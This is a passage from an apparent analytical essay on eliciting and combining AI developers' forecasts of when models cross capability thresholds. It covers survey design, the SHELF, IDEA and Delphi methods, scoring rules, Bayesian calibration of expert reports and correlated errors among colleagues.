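The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects regular forecasts from more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first surveys described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Because it is hard to judge objectively which scenario has come true, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match in December 2030.

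The average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the experts' probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticised this reporting.

Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, because progress by 2030 will be ambiguous enough that experts still disagree. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obvious that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first is sure that the rapid scenario will not win the most votes, while the second gives it a 23% chance of doing so. The answers alone do not show how many panellists hold each view.

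The reports had also left out the words "best match". Someone can choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without believing that every part of it has come true. The institute corrected its wording, but one forecaster from the panel had also misdescribed the question while defending the survey, so at least one of the people answering had been confused too.

Organisers can still usefully ask employees what share of their colleagues think a model has crossed a threshold, provided they ask separately for each employee's own probability and report the two numbers under different names.

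### Running a session

Once the question is clear, the organiser has to decide when experts should work alone and when they should talk to each other. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the group ends by agreeing on a single probability distribution.

1. The facilitator agrees the exact definition with the experts, sends them a summary of the evidence and gives them practice at judging probabilities.
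2. The experts review the evidence together and add anything that is missing. They do not yet give estimates.
3. Each expert privately writes down the shortest and longest plausible waits. She then gives her median, the wait that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and her quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group. The experts explain why they differ.
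5. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. The facilitator shows what it implies, such as the chance of a crossing within six months, and the experts adjust it until they accept the implications.

Asking what an impartial observer would believe means nobody has to give up their own opinion. One developer's quartiles might be 12, 18 and 30 months, and another's 24, 48 and 90. If the first has seen a promising training run and the second has seen similar runs fail, the group could settle on 15, 28 and 60 without either changing their mind. But the result depends on the facilitator's skill, and a senior manager in the room could pull the group towards her own view.

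IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Its sessions also include a discussion, but the experts never have to agree.

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. She then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.
2. The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts discuss the evidence and any different readings of the question.
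3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates with a pooling rule, usually a plain average.

The experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organiser has to convert their intervals to the same level before averaging. Suppose a developer's best guess for the acceleration of research is 1.8, with a range from 1.4 to 3, and she is 60% confident that the true value lies in that range. To get an 80% interval, the organiser would usually multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 1.8 − 0.4 × 80/60, or about 1.27, and the upper end 1.8 + 1.2 × 80/60, or 3.4. This is only a convention, and the resulting interval will be too narrow if she was overconfident.

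In the Delphi method, experts exchange views through the organiser over several rounds and usually never meet. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They answered anonymously, saw how others had reasoned and revised their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining these probabilities into one total, because the risks overlap. A company that asks about separate thresholds for hacking, weapons and automated research would need the same caution, since one new model could cross all three.

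The private estimates are the most useful part of IDEA for colleagues who already talk every day, because another meeting adds little if everyone has already heard the arguments. The organiser should collect the first estimates before announcing a meeting and ask each person what evidence they used and whether they saw it themselves. The discussion should concentrate on evidence that only some people have and on what the question means.

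SHELF's search for agreement better suits people from different teams who know different things and have no authority over each other. In a single team, agreement may just reflect a view the team already shared. Whichever method the organiser uses, she should keep the first private estimates, because they show how much people disagreed before the discussion.

### Why staff might shade their answers

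A developer may understand the question and still report a probability she does not believe. She may own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a model. She may not want to ruin a launch that her friends have worked on for months, or to create several weeks of extra paperwork for the safety team. These motives would lead her to understate the probability that a model crosses a threshold.

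Loyalty could lead a developer to play down the chance that her company's model has crossed a threshold, but to exaggerate how much it helps her when she is asked about uplift. Saying that the model makes her twelve times as productive compliments the people who built it and is also good advertising.

Other employees may want to raise the alarm. Someone who thinks the company is moving too fast could say 60% when she believes 30%, hoping to get stronger safeguards. Insider.gr, citing a Bloomberg article from September 2026, reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In response, the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams said publicly that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. At least some staff, then, will say alarming things under their own names. Although neither case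 shows that anyone exaggerated, an organiser can't assume that every bias points towards reassurance.

Secrecy can distort answers even when a developer does not want to influence the decision. She may know about an unreleased training result that only a few colleagues have seen. If a candid answer would reveal it, she may instead give a number she could defend with public evidence.

These motives make shading plausible, but they don't show how common or large it is. A forecaster who raised every employee's probability to correct for self-interest could make the forecast worse.

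### Anonymity and outside interviewers

Anonymity removes some of the fear of annoying a manager, but it is difficult to achieve in a group of sixteen. The organiser may need to know each person's team and how long they have used the model, and those two facts could be enough to identify them. Anonymous answers also prevent the organiser from asking what someone meant or tracking who was accurate over time. An outside body can solve much of this by giving each respondent a code and keeping the list of names. It could then ask follow-up questions and track accuracy without telling the company who said what.

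Anonymity does not remove the incentives created by owning equity or wanting to influence a decision. A shareholder profits from a smooth launch whether or not anyone knows how she answered, and an anonymous answer is harder to challenge.

Greenblatt wants outsiders to survey or interview employees, managers and leaders, ideally using the same questions at every company. An outside interviewer can ask why someone chose 10% instead of 30%, and employees may find it easier to be frank with someone who has no say over their promotion. However, an interviewer who works on AI safety may hear more alarming answers than one the company hired. The company can also choose whom the interviewer meets, and confidentiality agreements limit what staff may say and what the interviewer may publish. The company could instead let the interviewer choose names at random from a full list of staff who have used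 the model, and tell staff in writing that they may discuss unreleased results with the interviewer.

### Rewarding accuracy

A company could instead pay developers for accurate forecasts, using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which someone expects the best score if she reports the probability she really believes. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − x)²

where p is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A report of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. A report of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36.

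Suppose a developer believes that the chance is 60%. If she says so, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If she reports 20%, it is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.40. If she believed 20%, she would expect 0.16 for saying so and 0.32 for reporting 60%. She does best by being honest in both cases. In general, for someone who believes q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

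Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the distance between p and x, with lower scores being better, someone who believed 60% would expect a score of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by pretending to be certain.

The Brier score gives developers little incentive to report small probabilities accurately, and these matter most when missing a threshold would be very harmful. A developer who believes 1% and reports 0.1% worsens her expected score by only 0.000081. If her bonus were $1,000 × (1 − score), she would lose about eight cents on average. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, penalises this mistake much more heavily relative to larger ones. Reporting 20% when she believes 60% worsens her expected Brier score about 2,000 times as much as reporting 0.1% when she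 believes 1%, but worsens her expected logarithmic score only about 27 times as much. However, a report of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so organisers who use it usually set a minimum probability.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Both scores need an outcome, which many threshold questions never get. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In theory, if those others are careful and honest, the best way to predict their median forecast is to work out the right answer. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method for long-range questions in a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

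This assumption is doubtful inside a company. A developer who puts the probability at 40% but expects her colleagues' median to be 15% would expect a better score from reporting 15%. If everyone expects everyone else to play the risk down, reciprocal scoring rewards them all for doing the same. A comparison group from outside the company would have less reason to understate the risk but would also know less about the model.

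The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec invented, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Part of a person's score depends on whether her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. The other part of the score rewards a respondent for accurately predicting what people will say. Under the theory's assumptions, a respondent who expects everyone else to be honest gets her best expected score by being honest too.

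This can reward a minority for being right. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, give a numerical example that also applies to a capability threshold. Suppose 80% of staff would see reassuring evidence if a model had not crossed the threshold, and 70% would see it if the model had. Everyone knows these figures and starts from a 50% chance that the model has crossed. Someone who sees reassuring evidence then puts the chance of "not crossed" at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, so most staff will vote "not crossed" even when the model has crossed.

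If the model has crossed the threshold, about 30% of staff will vote "crossed". On average, staff will have predicted only about 25%, because they thought the model might not have crossed. "Crossed" is more popular than expected, so it is the better answer under McCoy and Prelec's earlier rule for two-answer questions. The first part of the truth-serum score would be about +0.18 for those who voted "crossed" and −0.07 for the majority who did not.

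McCoy and Prelec built a fuller statistical model on the same idea and report that it performed well on data from seven studies, with questions on topics ranging from art prices to skin lesions. These results are not evidence about AI developers. The theoretical guarantee for the simpler rule assumes an unlimited number of respondents who all reason perfectly. In a group of sixteen, the difference between 25% and 30% is less than one person, so a single careless answer could reverse the result.

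The predictions may be useful even without a score. People tend to think that others share their views, and McCoy and Prelec point out that this can be reasonable, since one's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. In an experiment they cite, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted 30%. A developer who plays down her own estimate may therefore still reveal something about her real view when she predicts her colleagues' answers, unless she plays down that prediction too.

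### When the answer also decides the release

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the developer cares about nothing except her score. Suppose her bonus is $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) and she believes there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Reporting 20% would reduce her expected bonus by $160. But she also owns $2 million of company shares, and a delay would reduce their value by 1%, or $20,000. If reporting 20% makes a delay five percentage points less likely, it saves her $1,000 on average, so she expects to gain $840 by understating the probability.

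A larger bonus only partly fixes this. Shading an answer slightly costs almost nothing under the Brier score, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between her answer and her true belief. If her influence on the delay is proportional to the change in her answer, reporting 55% costs her $2.50 in expected bonus and gains her $125 on the shares. Even with a $25,000 bonus, her most profitable answer would be 55%, and the company would have to offer similar bonuses to everyone it asked. A developer who wants to raise the alarm has an incentive to shade her answer in the opposite direction, and she may care about the outcome too much for any bonus to matter.

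The release decision can also determine whether anyone learns the right answer. Suppose the company will hold a model back if this developer reports 50% or more, and will then never run the trial that would settle the question. She gets a bonus only if the question is settled, so if she honestly reports 60%, she earns nothing. If she reports 20%, the company releases the model and runs the trial, and her expected bonus is $600. The bonus therefore gives her a reason to understate the probability even if she owns no shares.

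The company could pay her $750 whenever it holds a model back, which is what she would expect to earn by reporting almost exactly 50%. That would remove the temptation, but she would then earn $750 whether she said 51% or 99%, so her reward would no longer depend on accuracy when the model seems most dangerous. In theory, the company could restore the incentive by occasionally ignoring the forecasts and choosing at random whether to release a model, but no company should do that with a model its own staff consider dangerous.

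Bonuses therefore work better on questions that do not affect a release, such as how a model will score on next month's tests. The answers can show which developers are well calibrated, and developers have little reason to shade them. For the threshold question itself, a company can ask staff before it sets a launch date and include people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. It can also add safeguards at a lower probability, so that preventing them would take a larger misstatement. If the company adds safeguards at 50%, a developer who believes the probability is 55% can prevent them by answering 49%. She would have to claim to be almost sure that the model is safe if the company added them at 2%.

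## How should one developer's report change a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster expects some model to cross a threshold in about four years, and a developer who works with unreleased models says two years. Bayes' rule can determine how far the forecaster should move towards her estimate, as it did in the first section for a simple claim that a model had "probably crossed". But the forecaster now needs to judge how likely the developer would be to give each possible number, for each date on which the crossing might really happen.

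Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of expert advice that he considered wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. It treats an expert's opinion as an observation, like a reading from an instrument that may be inaccurate, so the person who wants the forecast has to model how the expert's opinions relate to the truth. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, worked through the case where each expert gives a mean and a standard deviation.

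Nuclear engineers took up the idea early because they needed probabilities for very rare accidents. *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (Apostolakis and Mosleh, 1979) uses operating experience, including near misses, to estimate how often reactor cores melt, then applies Bayes' theorem to update that estimate with one from a reactor safety study. *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions* (Mosleh and Apostolakis, 1986), which covers equipment failures in earthquakes, starts from experts' percentiles. The likelihood reflects the analysts' own view of the experts' credibility, including any systematic bias.

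### A likelihood for dates

Let θ be the natural logarithm of the true number of years until a model crosses the threshold, and let m be the logarithm of the developer's median. The forecaster assumes that m follows a bell curve around the truth, shifted by her bias:

m ~ N(θ + b, (k × s)²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the developer's stated uncertainty on the logarithmic scale. The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the forecaster gets s by dividing the distance between the developer's 10% and 90% points on that scale by 2.56.

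The bias, b, is the average error in her reports, measured on a natural-log scale. If b is −0.3, she typically reports a wait 74% as long as the true one, since e^−0.3 is 0.74. A developer whose dates are typically too late has a positive b.

The last quantity, k, corrects for overconfidence. If k is 1, her errors are as large as her stated range implies, and if k is 2, they are twice that size.

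The forecaster also has to assume that the width of the developer's range is not evidence about the date. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) makes the same assumption explicitly. The assumption could fail if, for example, developers gave wider ranges whenever they privately suspected that a crossing was close.

### Deriving the update

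The forecaster's prior for θ is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior at each value of θ is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood:

exp[−(θ − μ)² / 2σ²] × exp[−(m − b − θ)² / 2k²s²]

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in θ with a single peak, so the posterior is another bell curve. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives the peak:

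(μ − θ)/σ² + (m − b − θ)/(k²s²) = 0

Solving for θ gives the posterior mean, which is also the logarithm of the posterior median:

posterior mean = (1 − w) × μ + w × (m − b), where w = σ² / (σ² + k²s²)

The forecaster removes the bias from the developer's date and then takes a weighted average of the corrected date and the forecaster's own. The developer's weight, w, is larger when the forecaster is less sure and smaller when the developer's actual errors are larger. The posterior variance is (1 − w) × σ², where σ² is the variance of the forecaster's prior.

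### An example: four years against two

The forecaster's prior median is 4 years, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. The developer's median is 2 years, and her 10–90% range is 1 to 4 years. The natural logarithm of 4/1 is 1.39, so s, her standard deviation on the same scale, is 1.39/2.56, or 0.54.

If the forecaster takes her report at face value (b = 0, k = 1), it gets a weight of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.29), or 0.69. The posterior mean is 0.31 × 1.39 + 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.91, which corresponds to 2.5 years.

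Now suppose the forecaster has reason to think that b is −0.3 and k is 2. Removing the bias turns the developer's 2 years into 2.7. Doubling her uncertainty has the same effect as widening her range to between six months and eight years, the range of the developer in the first section. Her weight falls to 0.35, and the posterior median is 3.5 years.

| | Median | 10–90% range | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 2 years |
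|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's prior | 4.0 years | 1.4–11 years | 4% | 19% |
| Developer's own forecast | 2.0 years | 1–4 years | 10% | 50% |
| Posterior, b = 0 and k = 1 | 2.5 years | 1.4–4.4 years | 2% | 31% |
| Posterior, b = −0.3 and k = 2 | 3.5 years | 1.5–7.9 years | 3% | 19% |

In the one-year column, the face-value posterior probability of a crossing is only 2%, lower than both the forecaster's 4% and the developer's 10%. This is because the formula treats the prior and the report as separate pieces of evidence. Each makes a very early date unlikely, so together they make it even less likely.

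If the developer's evidence is separate, that conclusion is correct. But she has probably looked at the same benchmark trends as the forecaster, who would then be counting those trends twice. In the extreme case where she knows everything the forecaster knows, has further evidence from inside the company and is perfectly calibrated, the forecaster should adopt her distribution, with its 10% chance of a crossing within the year. So the forecaster needs to know what the developer's estimate is based on before using the formula. This matters a great deal to a company choosing safeguards for the next twelve months, because the median can move earlier while the chance of a crossing in that period falls.

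### Updating on a single probability

When the question is whether an existing AI model has already crossed the threshold, the developer gives a percentage. Kahn's *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2004) presents a similar model for this case, following earlier work by Lindley and Simon French. Kahn's model uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below.

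Kahn assumes that an expert's log-odds follow one bell curve when the event is true and another, centred lower, when it is false. Both have the same variance. For two such curves, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a straight line:

[(mean if true − mean if false) / variance] × (L − midpoint)

L is the log-odds the expert reports, and the midpoint lies halfway between the two means. Kahn calls the part in square brackets the calibration coefficient, κ. He defines the bias, b, as the distance from the baseline log-odds, L₀, to the midpoint. Adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the baseline then gives the updated log-odds:

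κ × (L − b) + (1 − κ) × L₀

The forecaster adopts the expert's probability unchanged when κ = 1 and there is no bias, and ignores it when κ = 0. Values in between shrink an overconfident report towards the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is 30% (−0.85 in log-odds) and a developer says 80% (1.39). If κ is 0.5 and she has no bias, the updated log-odds are halfway between the two, at 0.27, which is a probability of 57%. If κ were 1.5, because her past answers had been too cautious, the forecaster would go beyond her figure, to 92%.

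A low κ, such as 0.5, means that a developer's answers are more extreme than her knowledge justifies. It does not mean that she knows little. A developer who knows little and realises it will stay close to the baseline, and if she is calibrated, her κ is still 1. The forecaster can adopt her answer because it barely differs from the baseline.

In Kahn's model, the baseline represents the information that the forecaster and the expert share. A developer who reports exactly the baseline adds no new information, so the forecast doesn't change and the forecaster avoids counting shared evidence twice. Under this model, a forecaster with private evidence should keep the shared baseline and treat their own opinion as one more expert's report.

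Reports of 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so if κ is above zero, a single report of 0% would take the forecast to zero however unreliable the developer was. Kahn set a floor of 0.01% on individual answers in his tests. With a 30% baseline and κ = 0.5, a report at that floor lowers the forecast to about 0.6%.

### What a tick in the "below 50%" box can tell a forecaster

The statistical model also shows how much information Anthropic lost with the lowest box on its Opus 4.6 form. With the same 30% baseline and κ = 0.5, and assuming developers' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, their typical answer is about 54% if the AI model has crossed the threshold and 14% if it hasn't.

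A 30% forecast falls to 6% if a developer reports 1%, and rises to 35% if she reports 40%, because 40% is above the baseline.

On a form with boxes, both developers tick "below 50%". About 47% of developers would tick that box if the model had crossed the threshold, and about 82% would if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 47/82, or 0.57, so the forecast falls to 20% in both cases, and the forecaster can't recover the difference between their answers. The second developer's tick lowers the forecast even though her real answer was mild evidence that the model had crossed the threshold and should have raised it.

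### Estimating b and k from seed questions

The values of b, k and κ in these examples are made up. To estimate them for a real developer, an organiser can use seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. Perälä and colleagues describe experts as "faulty or uncalibrated measurement devices", and the organiser can estimate a developer's errors by comparing their answers to the seed questions with the correct ones.

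Suppose a developer forecasts how many months each of five internal milestones will take, and her 90th percentile is always twice her 10th. Her s is then ln 2/2.56, or 0.27.

| Milestone | Her median | Actual time | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes a coding test | 4 months | 3 months | +0.29 |
| New training method goes into use | 6 months | 12 months | −0.69 |
| Team fixes a known fault | 2 months | 3 months | −0.41 |
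| Model finishes a week-long task | 10 months | 8 months | +0.22 |
| Cost of running a model halves | 5 months | 12 months | −0.88 |

The log error is the logarithm of the ratio of her median to the actual time. Its average, −0.29, is the estimate of b. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.53, about twice her stated 0.27, so the estimate of k is about 2. If her stated ranges had differed in width, the forecaster would have given more weight to the questions with narrower ranges.

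Five questions are too few to estimate b and k precisely. If her errors follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for b runs from −0.95 to +0.36, so the waits she forecasts could on average be less than half the true ones or more than 40% too long. The interval for k runs from 1.2 to 5.6. Reducing the standard error of b to 0.1 would take about 28 questions.

To calculate κ for yes-or-no questions, the forecaster takes the average log-odds the developer gave to events that happened, subtracts the average she gave to events that did not, and divides the result by the variance within each group. In one test, Kahn estimated such quantities from half of a set of 768 medical records, using measurements on patients in place of experts. No developer will answer that many seed questions about AI.

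The organiser also has to choose seed questions that resemble the real one. Perälä and colleagues used answers from six fisheries experts who had estimated the size of various fish stocks as a fraction of their size before fishing. The true values were known because the stocks were either simulated or well studied. The experts' estimates were too high for badly depleted stocks and too low for healthy ones. A single value of b can't correct both errors, so Perälä and colleagues estimated each expert's bias as a function of the true value.

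Developers could make the same kind of error with dates, placing near events too late and distant ones too early. A forecaster could correct for this by fitting a straight line, m = a + c × θ, to the seed answers and reading a new report as (m − a)/c. If c were 0.5, a developer's cut in her estimate from two years to one would imply that the true wait had fallen to a quarter of its earlier length. But seed questions have to resolve within months to be useful, and the threshold may be years away, so the forecaster would be extending the line well beyond the data.

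A bias estimate based on seed questions also leaves out any effect of the motives for shading described in the previous section, because those motives affect threshold judgements but hardly affect answers to harmless seed questions. The organiser cannot fix this by asking more questions of the same kind.

Many developers will have no track record. For experts like these, Shirazi (2009), in *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework*, collected the past errors of experts in many fields and built a general likelihood from them. His review also describes a model by Alexander Shlyakhter and colleagues that widens every expert's distribution by a single factor, much as k does here. James Hammitt and Shlyakhter applied it to experts on climate change. A forecaster could start with values from such collections for a new developer and adjust them as that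 developer's own answers come in, though nobody knows whether AI developers make errors like those of experts in other fields.

### Why the open question cannot reveal the bias

The threshold reports themselves can't replace the seed questions for estimating b, because each report depends on θ and b only through their sum. A developer would typically report a median of 2 years if they were unbiased and the crossing were 2 years away, or if they halved every wait and the crossing were 4 years away.

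The forecaster's prior does slightly favour one. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of b starts at −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and the developer then says 2 years, a little earlier than expected. The estimate moves to −0.35, and its standard deviation falls only to 0.47. Even that small change comes from the forecaster's own prior view that 4 years was more plausible. Asking the developer's colleagues the same question would show how much their answers vary, but not whether they are all too early.

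The same applies to k. A single report gives a single deviation, which the forecaster can measure only against their own prior. The developer would therefore look precise if they agreed with the forecaster and overconfident if they disagreed, whichever of them was right.

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, offer a Bayesian method that needs no seed questions, which they say are hard to choose and add work for both experts and organisers. The method estimates how much experts differ within and between groups of experts who reason alike. It cannot correct a bias that all the experts share, because its equations have no term for one and treat the experts' medians as scattered around the value the forecaster wants. That could be acceptable for engineers estimating the erosion of a dam, one of the paper's examples, but it is riskier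 for employees of one company judging their own product.

### Being unsure about b and k

A forecaster who is unsure of b should not plug in a single best guess. If b has a standard deviation of τ around its central value, the variance of the report grows from k²s² to k²s² + τ², and the developer's weight falls to

w = σ² / (σ² + k²s² + τ²)

In the example with k = 2, setting τ to 0.5 moves the posterior median only from 3.48 to 3.54 years and widens the range from 1.5–7.9 to 1.5–8.3 years. The change is small because the forecaster was already giving her report little weight.

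τ matters much more for a developer who seems very precise. Even if she named one exact date and had no random error, the forecaster could not give her report a weight above 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25), or 0.72. The 90% point of the posterior would still be about three times the 10% point. Greater confidence from her would not narrow the posterior further, because the remaining doubt is about her bias.

Uncertainty about k matters most when the developer and the forecaster disagree sharply. Averaging the bell curve over a suitable spread of values for k gives a t-distribution, which looks similar but makes very large errors more likely. Lindley argued for using t-distributions instead.

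Suppose the developer's median is 3 months, with a 10–90% range from 6 weeks to 6 months, and the forecaster's prior median is still 4 years. If the forecaster takes the bell curve at face value, the updated median is 7 months, with a range of 4 to 13 months. Most of the probability in that forecast falls between 6 and 17 months, a period that the developer and the forecaster had each given less than a 10% chance. If the forecaster instead uses a t-distribution with the same scale and three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors fairly common, the median is about 16 months and the range runs from under 6 months to over 4 years. This wider forecast is a much better description of what the forecaster knows, which is that one of the two original estimates is badly wrong.

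### Does this only move the guesswork?

An obvious objection is that a forecaster who doesn't know how far to trust the developer has to guess b and k, and the formula may make those guesses look like measurements. Wilson and colleagues observe that researchers have studied the approach widely but rarely applied it, and Perälä and colleagues think this is probably because the likelihood is so hard to specify.

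The usual reply is that simpler methods rely on the same guesses without stating them. A thesis from the University of California, *On the use of quantitative judgment in risk assessment*, shows that existing ways of combining opinions are special cases of the Bayesian method. Suppose the forecaster avoids the formula and splits the difference between 4 years and 2 on the logarithmic scale, which gives 2.8 years. The formula gives the same median when b is 0 and k is about 1.5. The forecaster has in effect assumed that the developer has no bias and that her errors are about 1.5 times as large as she claims, probably without asking whether either is true.

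Stating the values also lets other people change them. Mosleh and Apostolakis varied the parameters of their earthquake model to see which ones mattered, and the forecaster can do the same here. These are the posterior medians for the developer who said 2 years:

| Assumed bias | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = +0.3 (dates 35% too late) | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| b = 0 | 2.5 years | 3.1 years | 3.5 years |
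| b = −0.3 (dates 26% too early) | 3.1 years | 3.5 years | 3.7 years |
| b = −0.6 (dates 45% too early) | 3.8 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Every entry is below the prior median of 4 years. The developer's report should therefore bring the forecast forward unless her estimates are typically less than half the true wait, and a forecaster can defend that conclusion without knowing b or k exactly. The size of the change is less certain, because the entries range from 2.0 to 3.9 years. If a company would act differently on a forecast of 2.0 years than on one of 3.9, its forecaster should publish the whole table and look for evidence about the developer's bias before doing other work.

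The reply is weaker if the forecaster chooses b and k after seeing the reports. A company could then choose values that gave the date it wanted, for example by deciding that its developers were alarmists if it wanted a late date. The forecaster would prevent this by writing down the values, and the reasons for them, before anyone answers. An outside reviewer could check them without seeing confidential research.

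## How much do more colleagues add?

A forecaster expects a capability threshold to be crossed in 4 years, and one developer says "2 years". After allowing for the developer's bias and overconfidence, the forecaster moves to about 3.5 years. If fifteen of the developer's colleagues give similar dates, the forecaster should move further. How much further depends mainly on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how much the sixteen developers tend to err in the same direction.

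Suppose that, once the forecaster has removed the bias, each developer's error has variance v (this is k²s² in the single-expert model) and every pair of developers has the same correlation. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, and taking the average divides the total by n²:

variance of the average = [nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

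If ρ is 0, sixteen people cut the variance to a sixteenth. If ρ is 1, the other fifteen add nothing. The effective number of experts is the number of independent people who would give the same variance:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of n developers' judgements is never more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent ones. Each developer's error can be split into a part that everyone shares, with variance ρv, and a part of their own, with variance (1 − ρ)v. The error of the average then has variance ρv + (1 − ρ)v/n. Adding people shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρv, which is the variance that 1/ρ independent judgements would give.

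| Developers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If ρ is 0.2, a company that polled 1,334 employees would have fewer than five effective experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they tend to be "remarkably low".

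### Sixteen colleagues instead of one

Sixteen staff members now give dates, and the average of their log-medians is the logarithm of 2 years. The forecaster still uses b = −0.3 and k = 2 for everyone, and each person's stated range is as wide as the first developer's, so v is 1.17. The update is the same as before, except that the variance of the average replaces k²s².

If the sixteen err independently, their average has a variance of 0.073 and gets a weight of 0.90, and the posterior median is 2.8 years. If the pairwise correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, the variance is 0.62, the weight is 0.51 and the median is 3.3 years.

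| ρ | Effective number | Median | 10–90% range | Chance within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2.8 years | 2.0–3.9 years | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 years | 1.7–5.4 years | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 years | 1.6–6.7 years | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 years | 1.5–7.5 years | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 years | 1.5–7.9 years | 2.6% |

The medians differ by only a few months, but the chance of a crossing within a year varies greatly. A company that takes precautions at a 0.1% chance would take them in every case except the one where it assumed independence. Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the false certainty.

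The same thing happens when developers judge whether an existing model has already crossed the threshold. In Kahn's log-odds model, the weight on each of n similar experts falls from κ to κ/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Suppose the baseline is 30%, κ is 0.5 and all sixteen developers say 50%. A forecaster who treats them as independent gets 99.7%, although none of them thinks a crossing is more likely than not. A forecaster who sets ρ to 0.5 gets 49%. When Kahn simulated ten experts judging 500 yes-or-no events, the formula that assumed independence got rapidly worse as he raised the correlation and the number of experts.

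### Why developers are likely to err together

Developers at one company mostly see the same internal results, so a test that overstates what a model can do misleads everyone who relies on it. Colleagues also discuss those results every day, and one person's reading of an ambiguous experiment can become the whole team's. Hiring makes their views more alike, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to a frontier AI company, and perhaps more likely to get the job. Once hired, they all hear the same leaders publicly predict when powerful AI will arrive. Many also own shares in the company, which gives them the same motive to bias their answers.

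A well-run elicitation can raise the correlation further. Wilson and colleagues point out that formal methods give all the experts the same quantitative evidence before they answer, so assuming independence "will always be problematic". Sharing evidence may still be worthwhile, because it also corrects individual mistakes, but an organiser who holds a discussion should not treat the sixteen revised answers as independent.

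### A shared bias is a different problem

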